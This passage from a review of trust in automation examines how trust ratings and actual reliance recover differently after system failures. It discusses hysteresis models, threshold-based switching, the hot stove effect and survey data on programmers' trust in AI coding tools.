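In the experiment with legal cases, a late error lowered people's stated trust in the algorithm without significantly reducing their reliance on its advice. Researchers who had recorded only reliance would have missed this drop in trust. Stated trust and reliance can also recover differently, with one returning to its earlier level while the other does not.

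### Four outcomes

Trust ratings and use can both recover, but at different speeds. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) let 40 people watch videos while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell at once and took some time to recover fully. They watched the road more while the car was swerving, but stopped as soon as it drove normally again. Ebinger and colleagues had expected this extra monitoring to fade slowly, as the loss of trust did. For a while, drivers were probably watching their videos again even though they still trusted the car less than before.

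The swerves did about as much damage early in the drive as late in it, unlike early failures in some other experiments. But the participants had all already spent about half an hour in the car on the first two drives, so even the early swerves were not their first experience of it.

Sometimes neither trust ratings nor behaviour fully recovers. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft life support system, with an aid that diagnosed faults. For one group, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. These students' trust dropped sharply and rose slowly over the next 15 diagnoses, all correct, but it never reached the level of a group that saw no error. They also kept checking the aid more, opening 97.4% of the information they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group. This gap did not appear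 to narrow over two hours, and it might have been larger if the researchers had not told everyone to check every diagnosis.

Experiments in which trust ratings recover but use does not are harder to find, but such cases are easy to imagine. A pilot whose autopilot malfunctions might fly by hand for a few weeks, then read that other crews have had no trouble and decide that the autopilot is as good as he used to think. By then he has become better at flying by hand and enjoys it, so he leaves the autopilot off. Most experiments are too short for people to improve this much at doing the task by hand.

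In the opposite case, a pharmacist's dispensing software suggests a dangerous dose. She uses it again the next morning because she can't fill all the day's prescriptions without it, but her trust in it hasn't recovered.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, also found that people's use of an aid changed more than their reported trust in it. Eighty people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's answer and could then change their own. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Over time, when the aid disagreed with them, people whose aid improved became somewhat more likely to switch to its answer, and people whose aid got worse became less likely to. Trust ratings hardly changed in either group.

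The evidence is fairly weak, because only the difference between the two trends was significant. People could also switch more often as the aid improves even if their opinion of it stays the same. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which is often when they are unsure and willing to switch. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with many correct answers that people feel sure of.

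### Why ratings and use separate

Trust is a matter of degree, but many systems can only be on or off. Under Lee and Moray's rule, a person whose self-confidence is 6 out of 10 uses an aid only while her trust in it is above 6. If a failure lowers her trust from 8 to 5, she stops using the aid and doesn't resume until her trust rises above 6 again, so a partial recovery from 5 to 6 would not change her use.

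| | Before | Just after | Later | Slightly later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Lost trust regained | – | 0% | 30% | 37% |
| Uses the aid | Yes | No | No | Yes |

When her trust rating has climbed to 5.9, she has regained 30% of the trust she lost, but she still uses the automation no more than she did right after the failure. After a further rise of 0.2 points, her use returns to its original level, although nearly two-thirds of the lost trust is still missing. If the failure had lowered her trust only to 6.5, her use would not have changed.

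A group of such people can appear to return to the aid gradually, even though each person uses it either all the time or not at all. Imagine ten users whose trust follows the same path, but whose self-confidence is 5.5 for five of them, 6 for three and 7 for two. All ten stop using the aid after the failure. Five are using it again when trust reaches 5.9, and eight when it reaches 6.1, so the group's use recovers to 50% and then to 80%.

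Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found that many people do go to extremes in how often they check an aid's alarms. Their 41 participants had to keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while an aid scanned a set of photos for threats. Between the first and last quarters of the experiment, the average share of alarms they acted on without checking the photos rose from 29% to 54%. By the last quarter, though, 31 of the 41 acted without checking on either more than 90% of alarms or fewer than 10%.

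A heavy workload can also keep people using a system they distrust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, argues that a very difficult task almost forces people to depend on automation to keep performing acceptably. The few experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour gave mixed results. In one, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, but also spent less time looking at the task it was handling. They may have been too busy to act on their doubts. If a failure comes just before a busy period, use may rebound for the same reason.

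Habit may lead people to use automation again before they trust it again. A driver who switches on the automation at the same junction every morning may do so the day after a failure without considering whether she still trusts it. People in the crowdfunding experiment who kept delegating from one round to the next may have been acting from habit, or they may have had a settled preference for delegating. Habit can also delay the return to use if a driver spends a month driving by hand and gets used to it.

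Ratings and behaviour may also reflect different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of measures, treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case decision. A programmer whose AI tool has damaged a database might rate the tool at 4 out of 10 but still let it write tests, which it has always done well. A year later, her rating might have recovered to 8, but she might still refuse to let it work on databases.

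A questionnaire can also measure kinds of trust that have little to do with use. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, only trust in the AI's competence predicted how much people relied on it, and only weakly. If people regain their belief that an AI means well but not that it is competent, its average trust rating may rise while they keep ignoring its advice.

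### Checking as partial reliance

People who have lost some trust in a system often keep using it but check its output. In Schuler and Yang's example, one person leaves the building as soon as a smoke detector sounds, while another looks for smoke or fire before deciding. Both may end up outside, but only the first has relied on the detector alone.

Measuring how often people use a tool, but not how much they check its output, can make a recovery look better than it is. For example, before a failure, an analyst might use an AI tool for 20 reports a week and save ten minutes on each. If she still uses it for all 20 afterwards but spends four minutes checking each one, her weekly saving drops from 200 minutes to 120.

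Distrust does seem to lead people to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who trusted an AI system less were more likely to consult the evidence behind its advice. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

The habit of checking can begin before people use a system for real work. Reichenbach and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had seen an aid fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards. In the spacecraft experiment, when the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of the 44 students who had seen an earlier error accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

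But counting checks can overstate how careful people are. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Most of these five seem to have looked at it without taking it in. Students who had seen an early error opened more information but didn't take significantly longer over it, so they may not have examined each item any more closely.

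### How well ratings predict behaviour

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, which includes reliance and compliance. People who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Patton's dissertation, which contains a version of the review, lists 25 correlations between trust and use, reliance or compliance. They average 0.15, so differences in trust explained only about 2% of the differences in dependence.

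The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest comes from a study of six people and the lowest from one of 18. Trust was more closely related to how much people watched the automation. Correlations with eye movements averaged −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This average comes from only two studies, one of which also had just six participants.

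These low correlations come from comparing different people, whereas recovery is a change within one person. Suppose Anna rates her trust in a car at 9 before a failure, 6 just after it and 9 a month later, while Ben's ratings are 6, 3 and 6. Both stop using the automation after the failure and later return to it. Each person's trust and use fall and rise together, but before the failure their ratings differ by three points while their use is the same. A weak correlation between people therefore means we can't tell from a rating of 6 whether someone uses the system, but a rise from 3 to 6 could still bring the same person back.

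How closely reported trust matches actual use also depends on what the questionnaire asks. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. The questionnaire covered people's intentions as well as their beliefs, and answers about what people intend to do are likely to predict what they do.

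Patton and Wickens also found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. This suggests that ratings might recover faster than use when a system improves, the reverse of what Holland and colleagues found. But Patton and Wickens compared systems of different reliability, and their result may not hold when a single system improves.

In theory, reliability affects trust, and trust then affects behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested this with 56 people who did two jobs in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was deciding whether to repair containers when an alarm signalled a fault. Participants could not check whether an alarm was true. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group.

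People who believed a larger share of the alarms were true responded to more of them (r = 0.65). Trust correlated less strongly with both perceived reliability (r = 0.30) and responses (r = 0.35). Based on these correlations, the effect through trust accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.65, or 8%. Wiczorek and Manzey found no significant effect through trust and concluded that people were instead working out the most efficient strategy.

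The payments support this view. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding was the better choice if more than half of the alarms were true. People responded to over 90% of alarms when 70% or 90% were true, but to far fewer when only half were. But their trust was lowest at 50% and somewhat higher at 10% and 30%. They may have been rating how predictable the alarms were, since alarms that are nearly always false are more predictable than alarms that are true half the time.

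If people respond to alarms according to how often they think the alarms are true, their behaviour after a period of frequent false alarms should recover as fast as that estimate does, even if their trust ratings lag behind. But the experiment did not test recovery, because each alarm's reliability stayed the same throughout. The result also may not hold for other systems. Patton cites studies by Chancey and colleagues and by Hussein and colleagues in which reliability affected dependence partly through trust.

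A measure of behaviour can fail to reflect trust for simpler reasons. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) compares trust ratings with hand positions for 25 drivers in a simulator. Drivers in a Level 2 group, who had to supervise the car, held their hands higher on the wheel than drivers in a Level 3 group, although the groups gave similar trust ratings. The researchers treated a higher hand position as a sign of lower trust, but they had told only the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel. The difference probably reflects the instructions more than distrust.

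Within the groups, hand position had almost no significant correlation with the ratings. The one exception was the opposite of what would be expected, with Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust holding their hands higher. With so few drivers, this could easily be chance. The study also didn't follow anyone's recovery from a failure, so at most it is a reason not to treat one convenient behaviour as a measure of trust.

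### AI coding tools

Outside the laboratory, the best-known example of use rising while trust falls comes from the annual survey of programmers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Its retrospective *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in the accuracy of AI meanwhile fell from 40% to 29%.

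The size of the fall is uncertain. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* gives a drop from 43% to 33%, based on the same survey. Stack Overflow acknowledges, in discussing students' answers, that a neutral option added in 2025 changed how people responded, so some of the apparent loss of trust may have come from people who moved to the neutral answer.

Stack Overflow's survey asked about trust in AI output differently in 2026 than in 2025, so the apparent recovery may not reflect a change in trust. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The most popular answer in 2026, which 48% chose, was that they trusted the output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted AI for low-risk tasks only, and just 7% trusted it for many tasks,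 including important decisions. A programmer who distrusted AI output in 2025, but used it and checked it, could choose the most popular answer in 2026 without having changed her mind.

In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Programmers who develop with AI mostly use it to write code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes are harder to contain. These answers fit the idea that people use a system they only partly trust by checking it and limiting its tasks.

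None of this is evidence of recovery from a failure, because the surveys don't identify a failure or follow the same people before and after one. The tools also improved greatly between surveys, and some employers may have required their use. Respondents choose to take part, and the question about use changed in 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. If sceptical programmers began using AI in 2025, average trust among users could have fallen without anyone losing trust.

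### What each measure can stand in for

How often people use a system is a good measure of how much they gain from it and how exposed they are to its next failure. It can measure trust only if they are free to refuse the system, have a workable alternative and are not checking its output. Few workplaces meet all of these conditions, so a return to normal use after a failure usually doesn't show that staff trust the system again.

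Trust ratings are a better guide to what people would do if they had more choice. The pharmacist's low rating is a poor guide to whether she will use the software tomorrow, but it suggests she would welcome a replacement. To judge whether ratings have recovered, researchers should compare each person's later ratings with their earlier ones, and ask about both the task that went wrong and the whole system.

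Records of checking are more useful for predicting whether people will notice the next error. They are most useful when researchers also test what people took in, for example by asking afterwards what the data showed.

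## Hysteresis between losing and regaining trust

If an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 60% and then climbs back to 90%, it passes 75% twice. People may trust or use the aid less the second time, although it works equally well both times. Researchers call this dependence on the past hysteresis, a term from physics.

The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the term "hysteresis" in 1881, from a Greek word for lagging behind, to describe magnets. Iron becomes magnetised in a magnetic field and keeps some of its magnetism when the field returns to zero. Removing the remaining magnetism takes a field in the opposite direction. A graph of magnetisation against field strength therefore forms a loop, with one curve for a rising field and another for a falling one. In research on trust, reliability corresponds to the field, and trust or use to magnetisation.

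Many physicists reserve the word "hysteresis" for effects that remain however slowly the applied field changes. Trust researchers use it more loosely, for at least four patterns: trust lags behind reliability; trust falls faster than it rises; people stop using a system at one level of trust and resume only at a higher one; or a failure lowers trust permanently.

### Telling the four patterns apart

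Suppose trust and reliability both range from 0 to 1, and trust moves 10% of the way toward reliability on each trial. Reliability falls from 1.0 to 0.5 by 0.005 per trial, then rises at the same rate. Trust comes to lag reliability by about 0.05, because at that distance both change by 0.005 per trial. When reliability passes 0.75, trust is about 0.80 if reliability is falling and 0.70 if it is rising. Trust also keeps falling for about seven trials after reliability starts to rise.

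This loop exists only because reliability keeps changing, though on a graph it looks like a magnet's hysteresis loop. The gap between the two curves shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 if reliability changes ten times more slowly, or if it pauses at 0.75 for 22 trials in each direction. The gap is therefore a lag, and Lee and Moray's equation for plant operators describes the same lag.

Now suppose trust closes 20% of the gap when it is falling but only 5% when it is rising. At a reliability of 0.75, trust is about 0.78 on the way down and 0.66 on the way up. The loop is lopsided, but it too almost vanishes when reliability changes slowly.

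When people adjust their trust after each success or error, losing trust faster than they gain it also does not make their trust depend permanently on how the aid used to perform. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, an error lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. If each success closes 5% of the distance between a user's trust and complete trust, and each error closes 20% of the distance to none, her trust in an aid that is right 75% of the time settles at an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. It settles there whether the aid used to be better or worse. If she gave errors and successes equal weight, it would settle at 0.75. In the experiment, people with more reliable aids also ended their 40 trials with more trust, so giving errors extra weight did not stop them from distinguishing good aids from bad ones.

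Some models include this asymmetry. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* allows gains and losses of trust to follow different equations, and fits them to data from 51 people. A good fit for such a model would show that trust rises and falls at different speeds, but it would not show that a failure has a permanent effect.

A thermostat may turn the heating on below 18 °C and off above 22 °C, so at 20 °C the heating may be either on or off. A user behaves similarly if she stops using an aid when her trust falls below 0.6 and resumes only when it rises above 0.8. At a reliability of 0.75, she uses the aid when reliability is falling but not when it is rising. With the 10% rule and the original speed, she stops when reliability reaches 0.55 and resumes when it reaches 0.85. If reliability changes ten times more slowly, she stops at 0.595 and resumes at 0.805. The range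 in which her use depends on the past narrows from 0.30 to 0.21, but it never gets smaller than 0.20, however slowly reliability changes. Her use therefore shows hysteresis in the physicists' strict sense, even if her trust merely lags.

Finally, suppose that once reliability has dropped below 0.6, the user's trust always moves toward a level 0.1 below the aid's reliability. This shift remains however slowly reliability changes. Unlike the effect of two thresholds, it produces a loop that never closes, because her trust settles at 0.9 even if the aid returns to perfect reliability and stays there. In a second decline and recovery, she would show only lag around her new, lower level, whereas a user with two thresholds would stop and resume at the same points as before.

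| Pattern, at a reliability of 0.75 | On the way down | On the way up | Gap | Gap at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Faster loss than gain | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Permanent shift of 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Two thresholds | Uses the aid | Doesn't use it | In use | Still in use |

If users' trust only lags, they will return after a faulty system is repaired, as long as it keeps working. If they have separate thresholds for abandoning the system and returning to it, restoring the old reliability may not be enough, because the system has to become better than it was when they were last content to use it. If their trust has shifted permanently, it won't fully recover even if the system becomes perfect.

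Using "hysteresis" loosely can hide these differences. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* uses the word for a ceiling that past violations place on trust, and describes recovery in its simulations as incomplete. But trust in those simulations usually ended higher than it was before the violation, and only a comparison with runs without a violation could show whether the ceiling still limited it. A single ratio of later to earlier trust can't distinguish any of the four patterns.

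### An aid that improved while trust fell

The most striking evidence that past experience affects trust comes from Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), whose first experiment is the one in the Dalhousie blog post described earlier. Participants played geologists who judged soil samples by colour. On each trial, they saw an aid's recommendation, viewed an image of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 for 1.2 seconds, and then chose the more common colour. They never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

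After 25 practice trials without the aid, all participants completed six blocks of 50 trials. The aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points per block, from 50% to 100%, for 53 participants and fell at the same rate, from 100% to 50%, for the other 45. The instructions warned that the aid's accuracy could vary by location, and each block began with a move to a new location, but nobody told participants whether the aid had got better or worse. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 before the task and after every tenth trial.

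Among people whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly at first and then declined, with a delay. Among people whose aid improved, trust declined steadily and did not rise even in the last block, when the aid made no errors.

In the second experiment, 49 new participants used an aid whose reliability rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust fell during the first block, when it was lower than that of participants who had started with the 50% aid. It then rose until the fourth block and levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust can rise as an aid improves, but only if the aid is reasonably reliable from the start. They suggest a reliability of about 70% as a target for new systems.

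Lag alone can't explain the first experiment if people were tracking the aid's performance. Under the 10% rule, someone who starts out too trusting loses trust only until her trust meets the aid's rising reliability, and then it must rise. Faster loss of trust doesn't explain the result either, because the last block had no errors to cause a loss.

People may have averaged everything they had seen, which could explain greater trust in the worsening aid at 80% accuracy but not a fall in trust in the improving one. By the end of the 80% block, the worsening aid had been right 90% of the time overall and the improving aid 65%, so averaging would produce a large gap in trust with no hysteresis beyond a long memory. But the improving aid's overall accuracy rose from 50% after the first block to 75% after the last, so averaging predicts that trust in it would slowly rise.

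The two main remaining explanations are that the bad start lowered trust permanently, or that people stopped judging how well the aid was performing.

### Lasting distrust or inattention

Without feedback, participants could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with what they thought they had seen. A participant who would be right on 70% of the images unaided would agree with an aid that is right half the time on 25 of 50 trials. She would agree with a perfect aid on 35, because it would contradict all 15 of her errors. As the aid improves from 50% to 100% correct, she therefore sees only two more agreements with each block. If she is sure of her own answers, she will mistake the 15 disagreements in the last block for errors by the aid.

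People can find changes in a robot's reliability hard to notice even when judging them is the whole task. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) describes an experiment in which 20 people judged these changes poorly.

But a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the people whose aid got worse had no feedback either, and their trust still fell with its performance, though with a delay. People who started with the 70% aid noticed enough improvement to trust it more. The evidence was weak in all three groups, but only the group with the worst start didn't respond to it.

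Inattention could still explain this difference if the bad start caused it, as the Dalhousie University blog post suggests. That would be an early case of avoidance keeping people from using evidence that could correct a bad impression, although the recommendation stayed on the screen throughout.

Among people who started with the 50% aid, accuracy rose with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they still followed its recommendations on at least some trials. Someone can follow a recommendation when unsure without keeping track of how often the recommendations are right. In the later experiment by Holland and colleagues, people's use of an aid changed more than their trust in it, which is consistent with this explanation.

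The experiments also cannot trace a hysteresis loop, because they compare different people who each saw reliability change in only one direction. No group used an aid of constant reliability, so they cannot show whether 300 similar trials lower trust by themselves. The people in the second experiment joined separately. Their aid was perfect for 150 trials and right 90% of the time overall, compared with 50 trials and 75% for those who started at 50% reliability. The higher initial reliability, the longer perfect run or both may have raised their trust.

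Rittenberg and colleagues have therefore shown that trust does not depend only on present reliability. Their results leave open whether trust would have stayed low if people had seen how good the aid had become. Little of the improvement was visible, so inattention after a bad start seems the more likely explanation.

### A hysteresis loop for trust

Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, modelled trust directly on Ewing's loop. Their diagram plots trust against how far the system has met or disappointed the person's expectations over their interactions so far. Trust rises along one curve and falls along a steeper one. The loop runs from mistrust at the bottom, where the person would rather reject the system, to calibrated trust at the top. The model assumes that the person has to keep working with the system, so recovery remains possible.

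In this model, a new user starts where the axes cross, moves onto the loop, and can't return to the starting point. This is reasonable, since a person who has learned how a system behaves can't go back to knowing nothing about it. Unrein and colleagues also propose that trust becomes harder to change the longer it stays very high or very low. For example, one failure after a year of good service might not lower trust at all.

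They collected no data to test the model, and the studies they cite support its parts but not the loop. One found that bad events affect trust more than good ones, so trust falls faster than it rises. Another found that robot errors damaged trust more at the start of use than after a long period. The evidence-counting model described earlier, which has no loop, also predicts that trust becomes harder to change with experience.

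Other experiments give mixed support for the idea that trust hardens with time. Itoh and colleagues found that longer runs of malfunctions had longer-lasting effects, as the model predicts. But riders in the driverless pod lost about as much trust from an incident on their fifth trip as others did on their first. Four trips may be too few for trust to harden.

The horizontal axis is also a problem because Unrein and colleagues count an expectation as met whenever events match what the person anticipated, even if the expectation was unsound. If this definition is taken literally, an operator who expects a system to fail and then sees it fail has had her expectation met, which should raise her trust. To test the model, researchers would need to replace this axis with something they can control, such as reliability.

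### Thresholds in a simulated plant

A model with two thresholds already existed, and its builders compared it with data. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe an operator who prefers automatic control to the extent that her trust exceeds her self-confidence. Leaving out random variation, her trust follows this rule:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × present belief about the automation's capability

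Self-confidence follows the same rule but depends on her belief about her own ability. The number s sets the inertia. If s is 0, trust never responds to events, and if s is 1, trust follows belief at once. Gao and Lee set s to 0.5.

In Gao and Lee's model, an operator gives up automatic control only when her trust falls below her self-confidence by more than a threshold, θ, and returns to it only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than θ. An operator whose trust equals her self-confidence therefore stays in whichever mode she is already using. Gao and Lee set θ to 0.27. Lee and Moray's rule has no such threshold, so including one adds hysteresis. Gao and Lee expect θ to be higher when a decision is risky or complex, because people then deliberate longer.

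Their data came from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls for ten trials at a time and grew steadily larger. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how operators divided their time between the two modes.

Gao and Lee also changed one setting at a time for a condition in which the model normally explained 79%. With no inertia in trust (s = 1), it still explained 77%. With no threshold (θ = 0), it explained only 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching modes within trials, whereas real operators usually stayed in one mode for a whole trial. So the slow changes in reliance seem to have come much more from reluctance to switch than from inertia in trust. But belief also changed gradually in the model, so setting s to 1 did not remove every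 source of lag.

This is good evidence that operators have some threshold for switching, but it is little evidence on whether they stop and resume using the automation at different levels of reliability. Gao and Lee assumed that the threshold was equally large in both directions, and they chose its value to fit the same data. The faults also grew gradually but ended abruptly, so nobody could compare an operator's choice at a medium-sized fault while the fault was growing with her choice at the same size while it was shrinking.

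In another simulation, Gao and Lee compared two kinds of automation that broke down and then recovered. Operators of one kind could see how well it was performing even while they worked by hand, as an air traffic controller can watch a radar display without acting on it. Operators of the other kind could judge it only by using it, as with a photocopier's automatic sorter. The two groups behaved alike until the faults ended, but then the operators who could see the automation's performance returned to it much sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust and reliance recovered quickly in some experiments and not in others.

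### Teams that drift apart

Colleagues can also affect where a person's trust ends up. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) simulated team members who took turns using automation and talked to one another. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that team members' trust converges, but their studies lasted only hours or days. Renata and Lee were interested in much longer missions, such as deep-space exploration.

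Trust is convergent if people end up at similar levels whatever happens early on, and contingent if small early disturbances lead to different endpoints. In the simulations, team members' trust did not converge, consistent with data from human teams. For example, one astronaut might be on duty during a brief glitch that a colleague only hears about, and months later the two might still disagree about how much to trust the system.

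Such a divergence resembles hysteresis because people can end up with different levels of trust in the same machine. But it doesn't show that trust falls and recovers along different paths. To test that, Renata and Lee would have to lower the automation's reliability in the model, restore it and check whether each member's trust returned. They suggest structured debriefs and shared displays of the automation's performance, which would give everyone more evidence in common.

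*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result about convergence. When simulated workers learned from their colleagues' experiences with an AI assistant, their trust levels moved closer together, while the average barely changed. The two models differ in their assumptions about what people pass on to one another, and choosing between them would require evidence from long-lived teams.

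Biswas's work also shows how a group could have hysteresis of its own. Workers can accept the AI's answers unchecked or be careful, and seeing others skip the checks makes skipping them more attractive. In a simplified version of the model, the share of people who skip the checks, u, settles where

u = σ(θ × (s × u − c))

Here s is the strength of the colleagues' example, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how reliably people choose the better option (it is not Gao and Lee's threshold). The S-shaped function σ converts an advantage into a probability. Because u appears on both sides, the equation can have more than one solution, but it has two stable solutions only if θ × s is greater than 4 and c lies within a certain range.

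With θ at 10 and s at 0.6, the group has two thresholds for c, at about 0.26 and 0.34, although no individual member has a threshold. If c is 0.3, either about 7% or about 93% of people skip the checks, depending on where the group started. A careless group would become careful only if c rose above 0.34, and it would then stay careful until c fell below 0.26.

Biswas found no hysteresis in the full simulation with the same values of θ and s. The simulated workers differed, chance affected their choices, and the advantage of being careful kept changing as they learned, so the group moved smoothly between careful and careless behaviour. A real workforce is at least as varied, which is a reason to doubt that groups often get stuck this way.

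### An experiment to separate the explanations

No study discussed here lowered reliability and then raised it again for the same people at more than one speed while showing them every outcome. An experiment that did so could distinguish the four patterns.

Participants would have an aid whose reliability starts at 100%, falls to 50%, and then returns to 100%. After every trial they would see the correct answer and the aid's answer, even if they had not used the aid. They would rate their trust every ten trials and could work alone at any time. This kind of switching between using the aid and working alone is practical to measure. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* found that drops in a robot's reliability affected when and how often people changed its level of autonomy.

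At 0.005 per trial, the full cycle takes 200 trials, or about 33 minutes if each lasts ten seconds. A cycle at a tenth of that speed would take 2,000 trials and more than five hours, so it would have to run over several days, and trust can change between sessions. A quarter of the speed is more realistic. The cycle would take a little over two hours, and plain lag would produce a gap of only 0.025 instead of 0.10. Researchers could also pause at 75% in both directions to let any lag disappear.

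They would need to control where the errors fall. In 20 trials at 75% reliability, chance will often produce three or seven errors instead of five, and runs of errors damage trust more than scattered ones. The safest method is to use exactly five errors in every 20 trials at that level, with the same spacing when reliability is falling and when it is rising. One more group should use an aid of constant reliability, to show whether trust drifts with time or boredom. Another should start at 50% reliability, as in Rittenberg's first experiment, but see the outcome of every trial.

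If the gap in trust shrinks in proportion to the speed at which reliability changes, trust is lagging, and the shapes of the two curves will show whether it also falls faster than it rises. If the gap disappears but people still resume using the automation at a higher reliability than the one at which they stopped, they have separate thresholds for stopping and resuming. If trust remains lower even after a long period at 100% reliability, the decline has lowered it for at least the rest of the study. Researchers should use an equivalence test to check that a gap has disappeared.

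People may not change their ratings of an AI after seeing whether it was right. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas (a different Biswas), Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people chose whether to use an AI's answer, learned whether it was correct and then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change on 67.3% of trials. On average, ratings moved about half as far as a statistical benchmark for learning from the feedback, but the ratings that did change moved about 95% as far as the benchmark.

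A person's trust rating may stay the same because her opinion hasn't changed, or because she rounds her answers or doesn't bother to report a small change. Rounding and unreported changes could make the ratings falsely suggest hysteresis. Suppose a participant's opinion follows the aid's reliability perfectly, but she moves the slider only when her opinion has shifted by five points. Her ratings will average about 2.5 points too high while reliability falls and 2.5 points too low while it rises. Changing reliability more slowly would not remove this gap, so it would look like true hysteresis. Researchers could guard against this error by also asking people to bet on the aid's next answer, and by treating a gap of five points or less as too small to interpret.

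A final group should go through the same decline and recovery without seeing any outcomes. If the gap appears only in that group, it comes from missing evidence rather than a lasting effect of the failures.

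## The hot stove effect and lasting avoidance

People who go back to working by hand after an automated system fails don't see its later successes, so their low opinion of it can last no matter how well it works.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March argue that ordinary learning from experience can explain why people and organisations so often seem to dislike risk and change, even if they have no such dislike.

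### Why bad impressions outlast good ones

People often learn about an option by trying it, and their first few results depend partly on luck. Those who have good luck at first overestimate the option, keep choosing it, and lower their opinion as they get more typical results. Those who have bad luck at first underestimate it and choose something else, so they get no further results that could change their opinion. The average opinion therefore ends up too low, even if good and bad luck were equally common.

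A person can end up too pessimistic without fear, anger or faulty reasoning. She may record every success and failure accurately, but her record will be skewed if she stops after a bad result. Denrell and March conclude that learning is biased against risky options, and new ones in particular. A risky option is more likely to start with a bad result, and a new option has no earlier successes to offset it.

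Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a user working alone is right 70% of the time. She knows her own record but not the aid's. Based on what she has heard, she starts as if she had already seen the aid succeed four times and fail once, so she estimates its reliability at 4/5, or 80%. She updates this count after every use and stops using the aid if her estimate falls below 70%.

If the aid fails on her first use, her estimate drops to 4/6, or 67%, and she quits. This happens to 10% of users. If the aid succeeds the first time and fails the second, her estimate is 5/7, or 71%, and she keeps using it. After that, only a cluster of early failures will make her quit.

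| Failure | Makes her quit if it comes by | Users who have quit so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | Use 1 | 10.0% |
| Second | Use 4 | 12.5% |
| Third | Use 8 | 13.9% |
| Fourth | Use 11 | 14.2% |

Few users quit later than this, because a long good record outweighs an occasional failure, and the total share who quit stays below 15%. Those who quit make 30 errors in every 100 tasks instead of 10. Most of them would have stayed if the aid had succeeded on the next use, which it had a 90% chance of doing. After a failure on the first use, that success would have raised the estimate from 67% to 71%.

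If an employer requires everyone to keep using the aid, a user's estimate after 100 uses with ten failures is 94/105, or just under 90%, whether the failures came early or late. When users are free to quit, the estimates of about 86% of them also approach 90%, but the rest stay at about 67%, and the average settles at about 87%. Users calculate their estimates the same way in both cases, so the lower average is due only to the freedom to quit.

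Overtrust, unlike undertrust, gets corrected because the user keeps using the aid. Suppose an aid is right only half the time but gets its first three answers right. The user's estimate of its accuracy rises to 7/8, or 88%. If it gets five of the next ten right, her estimate will have fallen to 12/18, or 67%, and she will have quit. Every user eventually discovers that this aid is worse than working alone.

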